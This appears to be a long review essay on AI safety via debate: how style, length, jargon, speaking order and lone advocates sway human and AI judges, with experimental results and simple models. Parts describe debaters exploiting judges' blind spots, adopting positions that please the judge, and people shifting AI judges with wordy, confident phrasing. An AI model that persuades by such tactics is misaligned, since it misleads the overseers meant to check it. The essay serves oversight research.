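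When nobody can give judges the answer, they have to verify something themselves, but it doesn't have to be the main claim. The confident witness lost credibility because of a mistake about what they had been doing earlier in the day, not about the accident. Judges can therefore use a spot check on a minor point to decide how far to trust a speaker's confidence, provided the speaker is about as reliable on minor points as on major ones. A careful deceiver would not meet that condition, because they would make sure to be right about anything easy to check.

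Most judges in the earlier studies get little of this help. A referee who rejects a sound paper seldom hears about it again. Investors do find out which of their companies failed, but only years later, when it is hard to tell whether the founder's charm influenced the decision.

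## What do these findings predict for a judge of AI debates?

A judge of AI debates will often get even less feedback than a referee or an investor. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers want debate for questions that have no other source of truth, because if they had the answers, they could train their models on them directly. The table compares the settings on feedback and four other points.

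| | Start-up pitch | Grant or paper review | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Face, voice and slides | Text | Text | Text |
| Number of sides | One | One | One | Two |
| Judge's ability to check | Little during the pitch, more before investing | Knows the field but is short of time | Knows less than the advocate | Knows less than the debaters, but each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes |
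| Feedback on past verdicts | Slow, and only for funded companies | Rare | Rare on hard questions | Rare on hard questions |
| How hard contestants adapt to the judge | Founders rehearse and learn from rejections | Authors learn from rejections | Training can use thousands of verdicts | Training can use thousands of verdicts |

A pitch resembles consultancy more than debate. Investors may ask questions, as the judge in consultancy can, but only the founder answers them. Even in a pitch competition, rivals present their own companies and don't rebut one another. The pitch studies are therefore better evidence about a lone AI advocate than about two AIs debating each other.

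AI training differs most from the human studies in the contestants' ability to adapt. A founder might pitch to a few dozen investors, while Irving and Askell cannot rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of millions of short human interactions. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest letting a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts decide most debates. The debaters could then practise against that model as often as the developers liked.

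These differences, together with the human findings, lead to six predictions.

### Faces and voices stop mattering, but wording doesn't

The largest effects in the pitch studies depended on seeing or hearing the speaker, so they wouldn't occur in a written debate. Gestures accounted for most of the difference in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, and Hu and Ma's Pitch Factor mostly measures vocal excitement. But readers respond to style too. Editing raised economists' opinions of papers, financial advisers seemed more knowledgeable when they gave overconfident figures, and a pointless equation impressed readers without mathematical training. So length, confidence and jargon should still sway a debate judge. The human evidence is weakest for length, resting mainly on the theory that people who don't check an argument judge it by how many points it makes.

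The prediction would be wrong if researchers made one side's text longer, more confident or more technical without changing its claims, and judges chose that side no more often than before.

Removing the voice also removes cues that help the judge. Irving and Askell describe an informal game in which two people argue about whether a picture, hidden from the judge, shows a cat or a dog. The judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because a human liar struggles to invent them that quickly. A language model might have no such difficulty. The findings therefore predict only that effects of face and voice will disappear, not whether judges will become more accurate.

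### A lone advocate misleads more than two opponents do

The support for this prediction is indirect, because none of the studies of pitches, grants or papers included an opponent. It comes from research on exposed mistakes, where the confident witness lost credibility once people learned of an error, and specific corrections reduced belief in repeated falsehoods. A debate opponent has a motive to look for errors and point them out. But the experimenters who corrected those falsehoods knew the answer, and a judge has no particular reason to trust a debater's correction.

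The prediction is about how often a judge accepts a wrong answer, whereas overall accuracy also depends on how often the advocate is right. Suppose that in consultancy, where the judge hears a lone advocate, the judge accepts the advocate's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. The judge's verdicts are then 50% accurate if the advocate is right half the time, and 74% accurate if the advocate is right 90% of the time. A debate in which the judge picks the true side 70% of the time would be more accurate than consultancy in the first case and less accurate in the second, even though in both cases the judge would accept a wrong answer 80% of the time in consultancy and only 30% of the time in debate.

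A fair test would therefore use questions where the consultant argues for the wrong answer, and would give judges about the same amount to read in both formats. If judges accepted the wrong answer as often with an opponent as without one, the prediction would be false.

### Style has more influence when checking is harder

The irrelevant equation and the superfluous neuroscience impressed non-experts but not experts, so judges with expertise on the point in dispute seem less likely to be swayed by style.

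A simple model shows why this should happen even if every judge gives style the same weight. Let $d$ stand for how clearly the exchange favors the true side in the judge's eyes, and $b$ for the false side's advantage in polish. Both are in units of the judge's random error, which follows a bell curve. The chance that the true side wins is then

$$P = \Phi(d - b)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the judge can check the arguments well, so that $d$ is 2, a polish advantage of 0.5 for the false side lowers accuracy from 98% to 93%. If the judge can check very little and $d$ is 0.5, the same advantage lowers accuracy from 69% to 50%. The difference would be larger still if judges leaned more on presentation when they couldn't check the content, as a sensible judge would while presentation still carried information.

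Researchers could test this by rewriting one side's prose in a debate and giving only some judges the source material. The prediction would be wrong if the rewriting changed verdicts as much among judges with the source material as among those without it. People don't always use knowledge they have, so the researchers would also need to confirm that the material helped judges check the claims.

### Equal polish cancels, but other inequalities don't

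In this model, $b$ is zero when both sides write equally well, so polish has no effect on who wins.

An experiment can easily miss the damage from unequal polish. Suppose researchers give one debater better prose and assign that debater at random to the true or the false side. With $d$ at 0.5 and a polish advantage of 0.5, the true side wins 84% of the time when it has the better prose and 50% of the time when its opponent does. The average is 67%, barely below the 69% for equal prose, even though moving the better prose from one side to the other changes the verdict in about a third of debates. Researchers therefore need to report the win rates for the two assignments separately.

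The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes an experiment with AI judges that comes close to this design. The experiment randomly assigns advocates to the sides of a legal case and repeats this 24,000 times. If the judges prefer one advocate, it cannot be because they prefer one side of the case. But that advocate may be winning through better arguments rather than better style, so a test of polish would also have to put the same arguments into different prose.

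Speaking order can also favor one debater. People in the experiment by Brooks and colleagues tended to choose the venture they had watched first. In Irving and colleagues' digit-guessing game, the honest player did better moving second, winning 90.4% of the time compared with 87.4% when moving first. Those figures are for games in which the liar had to commit to an answer in advance. Without that commitment, they were 81.5% and 67.4%. The judge was a program and the players used no words, so the advantage came from being able to respond to the other player's moves. Order can therefore matter for reasons unrelated to human psychology, and we can't tell from the human results which position will be better in a written debate.

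Earlier work found that taking turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore have both AI debaters write each round at the same time. They also prepare a second version of every debate with the arguments in the opposite order.

The evidence on unequal roles is weaker because none of the human studies compared roles like proposer and critic. A proposer has to defend a whole answer, while a critic needs only one good objection, so there is no reason to expect their styles to be equally persuasive.

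The claim that equal polish cancels out would be wrong if polishing both sides equally reduced accuracy as much as polishing only the false side. The rest of the prediction would be wrong if swapping the speaking order or the roles did not change verdicts.

### Hiding the model's name leaves style effects in place

Appealing wording was still associated with better scores when the Gates Foundation and the NIH hid applicants' identities from reviewers. Hiding which model wrote an argument is likewise unlikely to reduce style's influence on the judge.

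An experiment could show or hide the models' names and present each argument in plain or polished prose, in every combination. Arguments should gain about as many extra verdicts from polish with the names hidden as with them shown. A much smaller gain with the names hidden would count against this prediction and suggest that anonymity makes judges read more carefully. A much larger gain would also be surprising, since it would mean that judges who lose one cue rely more on another.

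A judge may still recognize a model after its name is hidden. Some NIH reviewers recognized applicants whose identities had been redacted, and a judge who uses a particular chatbot every day may recognize its phrasing. The model's identity would then influence the judge despite the blinding.

### Training on verdicts makes the effect grow

People seem to adapt to their judges too. For example, promotional adjectives have become more common in grant applications, although nobody has shown that they helped applicants win grants. Training a model on judges' verdicts makes the same kind of adaptation much faster and more systematic.

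Best-of-n sampling, a stand-in for training that takes little compute, draws several outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with an argument's soundness and 0.2 with its polish, and the two qualities are unrelated. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of 16 arguments will on average be 0.7 standard deviations sounder and 0.35 more polished than the average argument. At this stage, training on the verdicts makes the arguments sounder, even though the judge is biased toward polish.

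A debater defending a false answer soon runs out of sound arguments, but later in training it can still improve its phrasing and learn which mistakes the judge overlooks. In consultancy, where a single advocate addresses the judge, the judge's approval should therefore keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving. In a zero-sum debate, both sides can't win more often, so the effect would appear as the false side winning more often as training continues. The prediction is stronger for consultancy than for debate, because a debater's opponent is also learning and may limit the effect. The prediction would be refuted if accuracy kept pace with approval throughout training and judges became no more likely to accept false answers.

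Irving and Askell warn that experiments with unpractised debaters can give a false sense of security. Honesty might win at first only because the debaters haven't learned to lie successfully. The result that matters for a given judge is the one against debaters who have had every chance to find that judge's weaknesses.

### Would the human findings carry over?

One reason to expect these findings to apply to AI debate is that many proposed judges are human. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that developers should test whether people judge debates well enough instead of assuming it. They suggested that people play the debaters until AI systems were good enough to do so, since lessons about human judges would remain useful when training methods changed.

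Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have since made a broader version of this argument. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify the work. A related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, argues that familiar biases already distort the feedback used to train AI systems, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant starting figure pulls a person's estimate towards it. But the proposal notes that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text, the kind of judgement a debate judge has to make.

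Adding reviewers to a panel doesn't remove a bias they share. Buhl and colleagues expect the same problem in training, where only random mistakes average out over many verdicts. They think moral and emotional biases will probably matter less in debates about AI research, but that cognitive biases and reasoning failures will remain.

The strongest objection to applying the human findings to AI debate is that the people in those studies judged without help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes debate's safety mechanism as comparative, because each side exposes the other's errors, which leaves the judge less to work out. If a debater adds a pointless equation, the opponent can say so. Irving and Askell imagine adding a debate to the résumé experiment, where arguing against a candidate because of their name might sound so obviously racist that it would put off at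 least some judges.

Pointing out empty rhetoric is useful only if the judge accepts the point. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states this condition and notes that even trained judges show anchoring and make statistical errors. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if the opponent exposes a flaw in any of its arguments, but they worry that a judge who has seen one of the debater's arguments refuted may still believe another that is more emotionally convincing.

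Irving and Askell saw an honest debater lose an informal debate about theoretical computer science. The layperson judging it had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different question, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly. Two informal debates prove little, but the first shows that an honest debater needs to know what has misled the judge.

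Debate can also shrink a question until the judge can check it, as in the example of counting primes. Irving and colleagues think the same could work for a proof thousands of pages long, because a judge who doesn't know what all the terms mean can still see whether a single logical step follows. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, studies debates of this kind, which break a complex problem into simpler ones. In the model above, shrinking the question raises $d$, so even a large difference in polish may no longer change the verdict.

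Some questions don't shrink this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to whether another is scheming. Experts can disagree about that even after a debate has isolated the question. Breaking up an argument can also hide a change in a term's meaning. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater might use the same term in different senses in different parts, and a judge who sees only the last part would not notice. UK AISI reports that dishonest debaters in earlier human experiments could win with ambiguous language.

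Developers have options that investors and journal editors mostly lack. They can select and train judges, drop the kinds of questions people judge badly, or, as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes, design the debate to tolerate some systematic error. The human studies show what to expect from judges when developers take none of these steps.

The predictions about wording and difficulty are the safest, because a person judging a debate on an unfamiliar subject is much like the readers in the human studies. The predictions about opponents and training go well beyond the conditions of those studies, so the studies suggest the direction of the effects but not their size. Experiments with human debaters can't fully resolve this uncertainty, because people may lie badly if they dislike lying or have had little practice. An honest debater who beats them might still lose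 to a model trained to win.

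## Does an opponent protect human judges from style?

An opponent can object when the other side pads its case or hides behind technical terms. Founders and grant applicants had no such opponent. Experiments have measured whether style still sways human judges who read both sides, and how often judges reach the truth with and without an opponent.

### Detective stories with one side altered

The most direct test of style is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Gefei Liu and four colleagues at Brown University. They had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit. The other accused an innocent person, chosen because readers of the story had suspected them most. Each side presented some facts, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. Neither side could invent evidence, and the judges read only the debate,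 not the story.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68. In each altered debate, one side had extra length, specialist-sounding vocabulary, fallacious reasoning or anchoring, which here meant building its argument around facts it had stated at the start. Half of the alterations helped the true side and half the false side. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

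The alterations moved verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Judges chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when its text was altered and 50% when its opponent's was. The average effect is half of this gap of about 17 points because the gap compares altering one side with altering the other.

| Feature added to one side | Shift toward that side, in percentage points | 95% range |
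|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four features had a statistically significant effect by itself. Each estimate is based on about 75 judges, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The estimates are also too close together, given their uncertainty, to show which feature works best.

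Not all of these features are style. A fallacy is a defect in the substance of an argument, so missing one is a different mistake from being impressed by long words. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason. Jargon is the clearest test of style because Liu and colleagues changed only the wording and kept the evidence and planned arguments the same. The estimated effect of jargon is close to the average, but it could be zero.

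Six AI models also screened the debates before any person saw them, judging each altered debate and its plain counterpart. The researchers kept an altered debate only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. An unscreened attempt to sound impressive would probably have had a smaller effect on people. But training a model against a judge also reinforces whatever has worked before, so the screened figure may be more useful for predicting what a trained debater could do.

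The experiment's most important limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the altered presentation. When the researchers altered one side, they left the other side's text exactly as it was in the plain debate. The opponent was therefore rebutting a version the judge never saw, and could not point out that the jargon was empty or that an inference didn't follow. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence people even when the opposing side has the chance to respond, but their opponents could respond only to the accusation itself. The experiment shows that reading both sides doesn't by itself make people immune to presentation effects. It didn't test how well a debater who noticed the trick could counter it.

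### What the judges noticed

Judges were poor at detecting the alterations. When the researchers asked after the verdict, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported some bias in it, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% could name the altered side, and 11% could name both the side and the feature.

Judges who correctly named the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the alteration may have helped them resist it, but they named the side after giving their verdict, and people who have just decided against a side may be more willing to call it biased. Judges who said they were already familiar with the bias followed it as often as the others.

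Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, since the judges who felt surest of their verdicts were right less than half the time. Those who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but nearly all of them had read one of the two easier stories. In one of those stories, judges who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than those who cited something else. They also sided with the altered text 69% of the time, so attention to evidence didn't protect them from the influence of the altered text.

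Judges were right just over 51% of the time in both the plain and the altered debates. Some verdicts changed, but this didn't show up in average accuracy because the alterations helped each side equally often.

That 51% is also barely better than chance. The researchers had chosen innocent suspects who could easily seem guilty, and they had no comparison group that read the story or heard from one side only, so their results can't show whether debate helped these judges.

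### When debate helps people find the truth

Early results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the participants' accuracy.

The first clear successes came from a different setup, in which the debaters could read and quote a story that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues used it in their 2023 experiment, where debate beat consultancy by ten points. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, used the same kind of setup with language models as debaters and a tool that checked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges again did better with debate, and making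 the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Verified quotations give the judge evidence that doesn't depend on either debater's manner. If one side claims that a character never left home, the other can quote the sentence in which she boards a train. Debaters then persuade partly by finding the decisive sentence, so more persuasive debaters can also lead judges to the truth more often. But most questions that developers want to settle by debate have no hidden text containing the answer. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the 2024 results, debate without such a text did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

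Carro and colleagues then tested human judges without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the American government banned supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. People chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

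Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not statistically significant.

These figures are weaker evidence of a difference between the two formats than they appear. The study split 507 participants across five conditions, and the percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, chance could easily produce the gap between their final figures of 57.6% and 48.8%. The debate group also happened to start below 50%. A group that starts low by chance would tend to improve just by guessing again, so part of the 16-point gain may have nothing to do with the arguments.

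Other groups in the study further support the finding. Some participants read a debate and then discussed it with other people. When their answers from before the discussion are pooled with those of the main debate group, accuracy after reading was 61.3% across roughly 200 people. A group that large would rarely score so far above 50% by chance. In the pooled group, people who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. Confidence was informative here, unlike in the detective stories, perhaps because the debates gave people facts they could recognize as decisive.

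Carro and colleagues also asked whether a debate about one statement helped people judge a related one. Accuracy on the related statements was 58.4%, about the same as on the debated ones, but it was not clearly better than chance.

These results come from truthful models playing a role. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward agreement. A model that had learned to lie well could be a harder opponent. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

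### Juries of people and juries of models

Several judges may be better than one if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes produced the best result in the study, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both results come from reanalyzing participants' existing answers.

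Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. People who talked the debate over in small groups were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. When the other two group members were language models, the human judges' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

The jury results are encouraging about accuracy but provide little evidence on whether judges are protected from style, because voting can't cancel a bias that the judges share.

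The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges, all of them weaker models than the debaters. The table shows accuracy for judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
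| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate and could be misled by it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. In their summary of Elasky and colleagues' work, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

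AI juries did not significantly improve on single AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The researchers had instructed some judges to start with a true general belief and others with a false one. When the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they gave in more often when they were right. In panels of three, judges abandoned a correct minority view 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy.

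By contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas. The experiment can't show whether the different models or the different personas caused the improvement.

### A lone adviser who is wrong

Overall accuracy doesn't show how well judges do when an AI argues for something false, which is the case that matters most for safety. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) provide the figures needed to examine that case in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as both debaters or as a lone consultant. It had reference sources to cite, and judges could question it between rounds. The study covered 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

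Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The consultant argued for the true answer in roughly half the sessions, and comparing those sessions with the rest shows where the difference comes from.

| | Judge accepted the true answer | Judge accepted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant arguing for the true answer | 84% | 16% |
| Consultant arguing for the false answer | 37% | 63% |
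| Debate | 70% | 30% |

A lone consultant arguing a false case won 63% of the time, while a debater arguing one won 30% of the time. This is good evidence that a lone advocate misleads people more than one who faces an opponent. The comparison is not perfectly even, because in a debate the judge also reads a second advocate's text. The sessions are also not fully independent, because the same people judged many of them.

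With an opponent present, judges also accepted the true answer less often than when a consultant argued for it unopposed. These figures imply that judges would be more accurate with consultancy than with debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time and people trusted it as much as they did here. Many AI systems are right more often than that on ordinary questions. Debate has the advantage when the model is wrong or has a reason to deceive.

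Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream views than for skeptics. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate, and they abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, against 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Skeptics' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Skeptics improved with both formats, and debate's advantage was smaller for them because a single adviser did them less harm than it did mainstream judges.

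Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so people who read a debate did only slightly better than that, and people who heard a lone consultant did worse.

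In a second experiment, Rahman and colleagues used language models as judges instead of people. Models that played characters with human-like backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, while models without a character reached 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

### Beating simple deference

If a model is usually right, people can do well by believing whatever it says. An oversight method has to do better than that, or the judge adds nothing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that earlier research had not always met this standard.

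Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with a language model answered factual questions better than either the people or the model alone. Conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for wrong answers, and people who sent no messages did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew and deferred to the model when they didn't, rather than learning to cross-examine it, as had seemed to be the case. That strategy beats both partners without anyone detecting an error. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

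In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and could look things up online. Half of them also received questions from the model to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even the wrong ones.

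Confirmation bias would produce this result, since people who expect a claim to be true tend to look for support and discount evidence against it. The result also suggests a limit to the advice that judges should check for themselves, because checking helps only if the judge is prepared to find that the answer is wrong.

Debates between two copies of a model can reduce this problem if a researcher assigns each copy an answer to defend, because the judge then has no favored answer to confirm. Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debates, and they say their results provide little evidence about how well more elaborate methods would work.

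Longer debates are usually free-form. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters write ordinary prose, include evidence where they can, and have the judge decide on the whole transcript. This leaves far more room for style than the original proposal, which narrows a dispute to a single checkable step. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

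### Who speaks first, and who believes their case

Speaking order may influence people at least as much as the alterations in the detective debates did. Judges in those debates were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the first speaker, but differences in difficulty between the stories could also explain it. The true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. If the stories in which it spoke first were easier, judges would have shown the same pattern without preferring either position. Accuracy varied greatly by story, from 29% to 72% among judges who explained their verdicts. Because each of the four stories had only one speaking order, the study cannot separate the two explanations.

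*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite preference in an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tended to favor whoever spoke second when debaters took turns. Second speakers also had the last word in the detective debates, but it doesn't seem to have helped them with human judges. Running each debate in both orders is an easy precaution against either preference.

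The 2025 experiments also tested whether debaters argue better when they believe what they say. The researchers asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions several times, with different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model held a steady view. The models then debated one another, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite, and won more often when they defended their own.

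This fits the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the questions had no correct answers, so the result is about sincerity, and a sincere debater can be wrong. The judge was also a language model that may have shared many of the debaters' opinions, in which case a debater who argued for its own view would often have been arguing for one the judge already held.

A separate AI evaluator compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. It rated the arguments against the model's view higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. So the better-rated argument was not always on the winning side, at least with AI judges. When the researchers described the judge's outlook beforehand, the models also tended to choose a position that would please the judge over their own.

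### Why debate can help while style still sways

Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a lone adviser and found that an opponent made false answers much less successful. Liu and colleagues compared debates with other debates and found that changing how one side argued could still change the verdict. A judge can therefore do better with an opponent than without one and still be swayed by impressive prose.

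In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang and colleagues found that style and argument strength both influenced audiences in public debates between people. They studied 118 debates decided by audience vote. A model that used only features of the speakers' language predicted the winner 66% of the time, and one that also accounted for argument strength reached 74%. But an audience can vote for the side that is wrong, and the researchers inferred which arguments were strong partly from which ones went with winning, so a popular bad argument could have counted as a strong one.

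A rough calculation shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose again that the true side wins with probability $\Phi(d - b)$, where $d$ is how clearly the exchange favors the truth and $b$ is the false side's advantage in style. When judges are close to evenly split, as they were over the detective stories, a shift of 8.6 points corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.22. The 70% accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' debates corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.53.

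In the COVID-19 debates, that stylistic advantage would lower judges' accuracy from 70% to about 62% if the false side had it, and raise it to about 77% if the true side did. Even 62% is well above the 37% accuracy of judges who heard a single consultant arguing a false case, with no opponent. These numbers come from different people judging different subjects, so they show only that the findings are compatible and can't be used to predict what a real system would do.

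The calculation also assumes that the stylistic advantage stays small, but training debaters to win gives them an incentive to increase it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call this incentive to persuade the judge a "fundamental tension" in debate.

None of these experiments measured how much of style's influence an opponent can remove. To measure that, researchers would have to show judges a lone adviser's text in either a plain or a jargon-filled version, then use the same text in debates where the opponent can read it and reply. If jargon added as many favorable verdicts in the debates as it did for the lone adviser, the opponent would be protecting judges from false claims but not from style. If the gain shrank only when the opponent pointed out the jargon, the protection would depend on debaters knowing what impresses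 the judge and being willing to say so.

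## Are AI judges harder to sway than people?

Developers who train models through debate will probably use AI judges for most verdicts, because they cost much less than human judges. AI judges are also easier to test. A person who reads the same exchange twice remembers the first reading, so most experiments on people compare different groups of readers. A language model doesn't remember an earlier prompt unless someone includes it in the next one, so researchers can show the same judge two versions of a text and count how often its verdict changes.

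### Counting changed verdicts

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses the standard form of this test. The judge receives a question, two answers and an instruction to compare them on six criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness, while ignoring their order and length. It writes a short explanation that ends with its choice. The researchers then change one thing that shouldn't matter. They swap the two answers, or they take one answer and pad it, rewrite it in an angry or cheerful tone, add an invented citation, or state that 90% of people prefer it.

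AI judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so a simple count of changed verdicts mixes bias with chance. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each original prompt twice and calculate

$$\text{excess} = \text{share changed by the alteration} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

If swapping the answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the excess is 8 points. Under this test, a judge counts as biased when the excess is reliably above 5 points.

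Results also depend on which answer the researchers alter. A judge that penalizes padding will look accurate if the padding is always on the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues found this effect with invented citations. A typical judge of one type tended to avoid the answer with the citation, so its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

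### Which biases have faded

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a test of chat models, and helped make AI judges popular. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, strong AI judges in that work agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but they also favored answers based on position, length and whether the judge had written the answer itself.

Position bias has almost disappeared from the best recent judges. Lukassen and colleagues compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in the older judges and at most 6 in the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five 2026 judges penalised padding enough to count as biased. The newer judges were no less sensitive to emotional tone or invented citations than the older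 ones. Averaged over all twelve tests, the newer judges' excess ranged from 8.6 to 11.3 points, against 8.7 for GPT-4o, so overall they were not clearly less biased than a good judge from 2024.

Some of these reactions may be reasonable. The citations were fake and sometimes implausible, so a judge might be right to distrust them. An angry rewrite of a math solution may also be less clear than the original, and nobody checked whether people would also have preferred the original.

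Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. The typical 2026 judge costs 37 times as much as these models. All eight had a position bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore order, and five were swayed by claims about what most people prefer. Such a claim changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and 26 or 27 for two typed models built on it. Adapting a model to give cheap verdicts can therefore bring back a weakness that was small in the original model.

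Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges from two model families on 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard to judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% from the more accurate MiniMax models. Measured bias from harmless padding was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, higher accuracy correlated almost perfectly with fewer changed verdicts, but every judge changed some. These figures aren't corrected for chance and come from deliberately difficult pairs, so they are not directly comparable with the single-digit results for position in Lukassen and colleagues' study. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed that people can deliberately exploit such weaknesses, using wordiness and confident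 phrasing to shift an AI judge's verdict between identical summaries.

### Why more jurors add little

Yang and colleagues also tested juries. They sampled the same model several times, took a majority vote, and measured how strongly the errors went together. Let $p$ be one juror's accuracy and $\rho$ the correlation between errors. They model each question as having its own chance of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with

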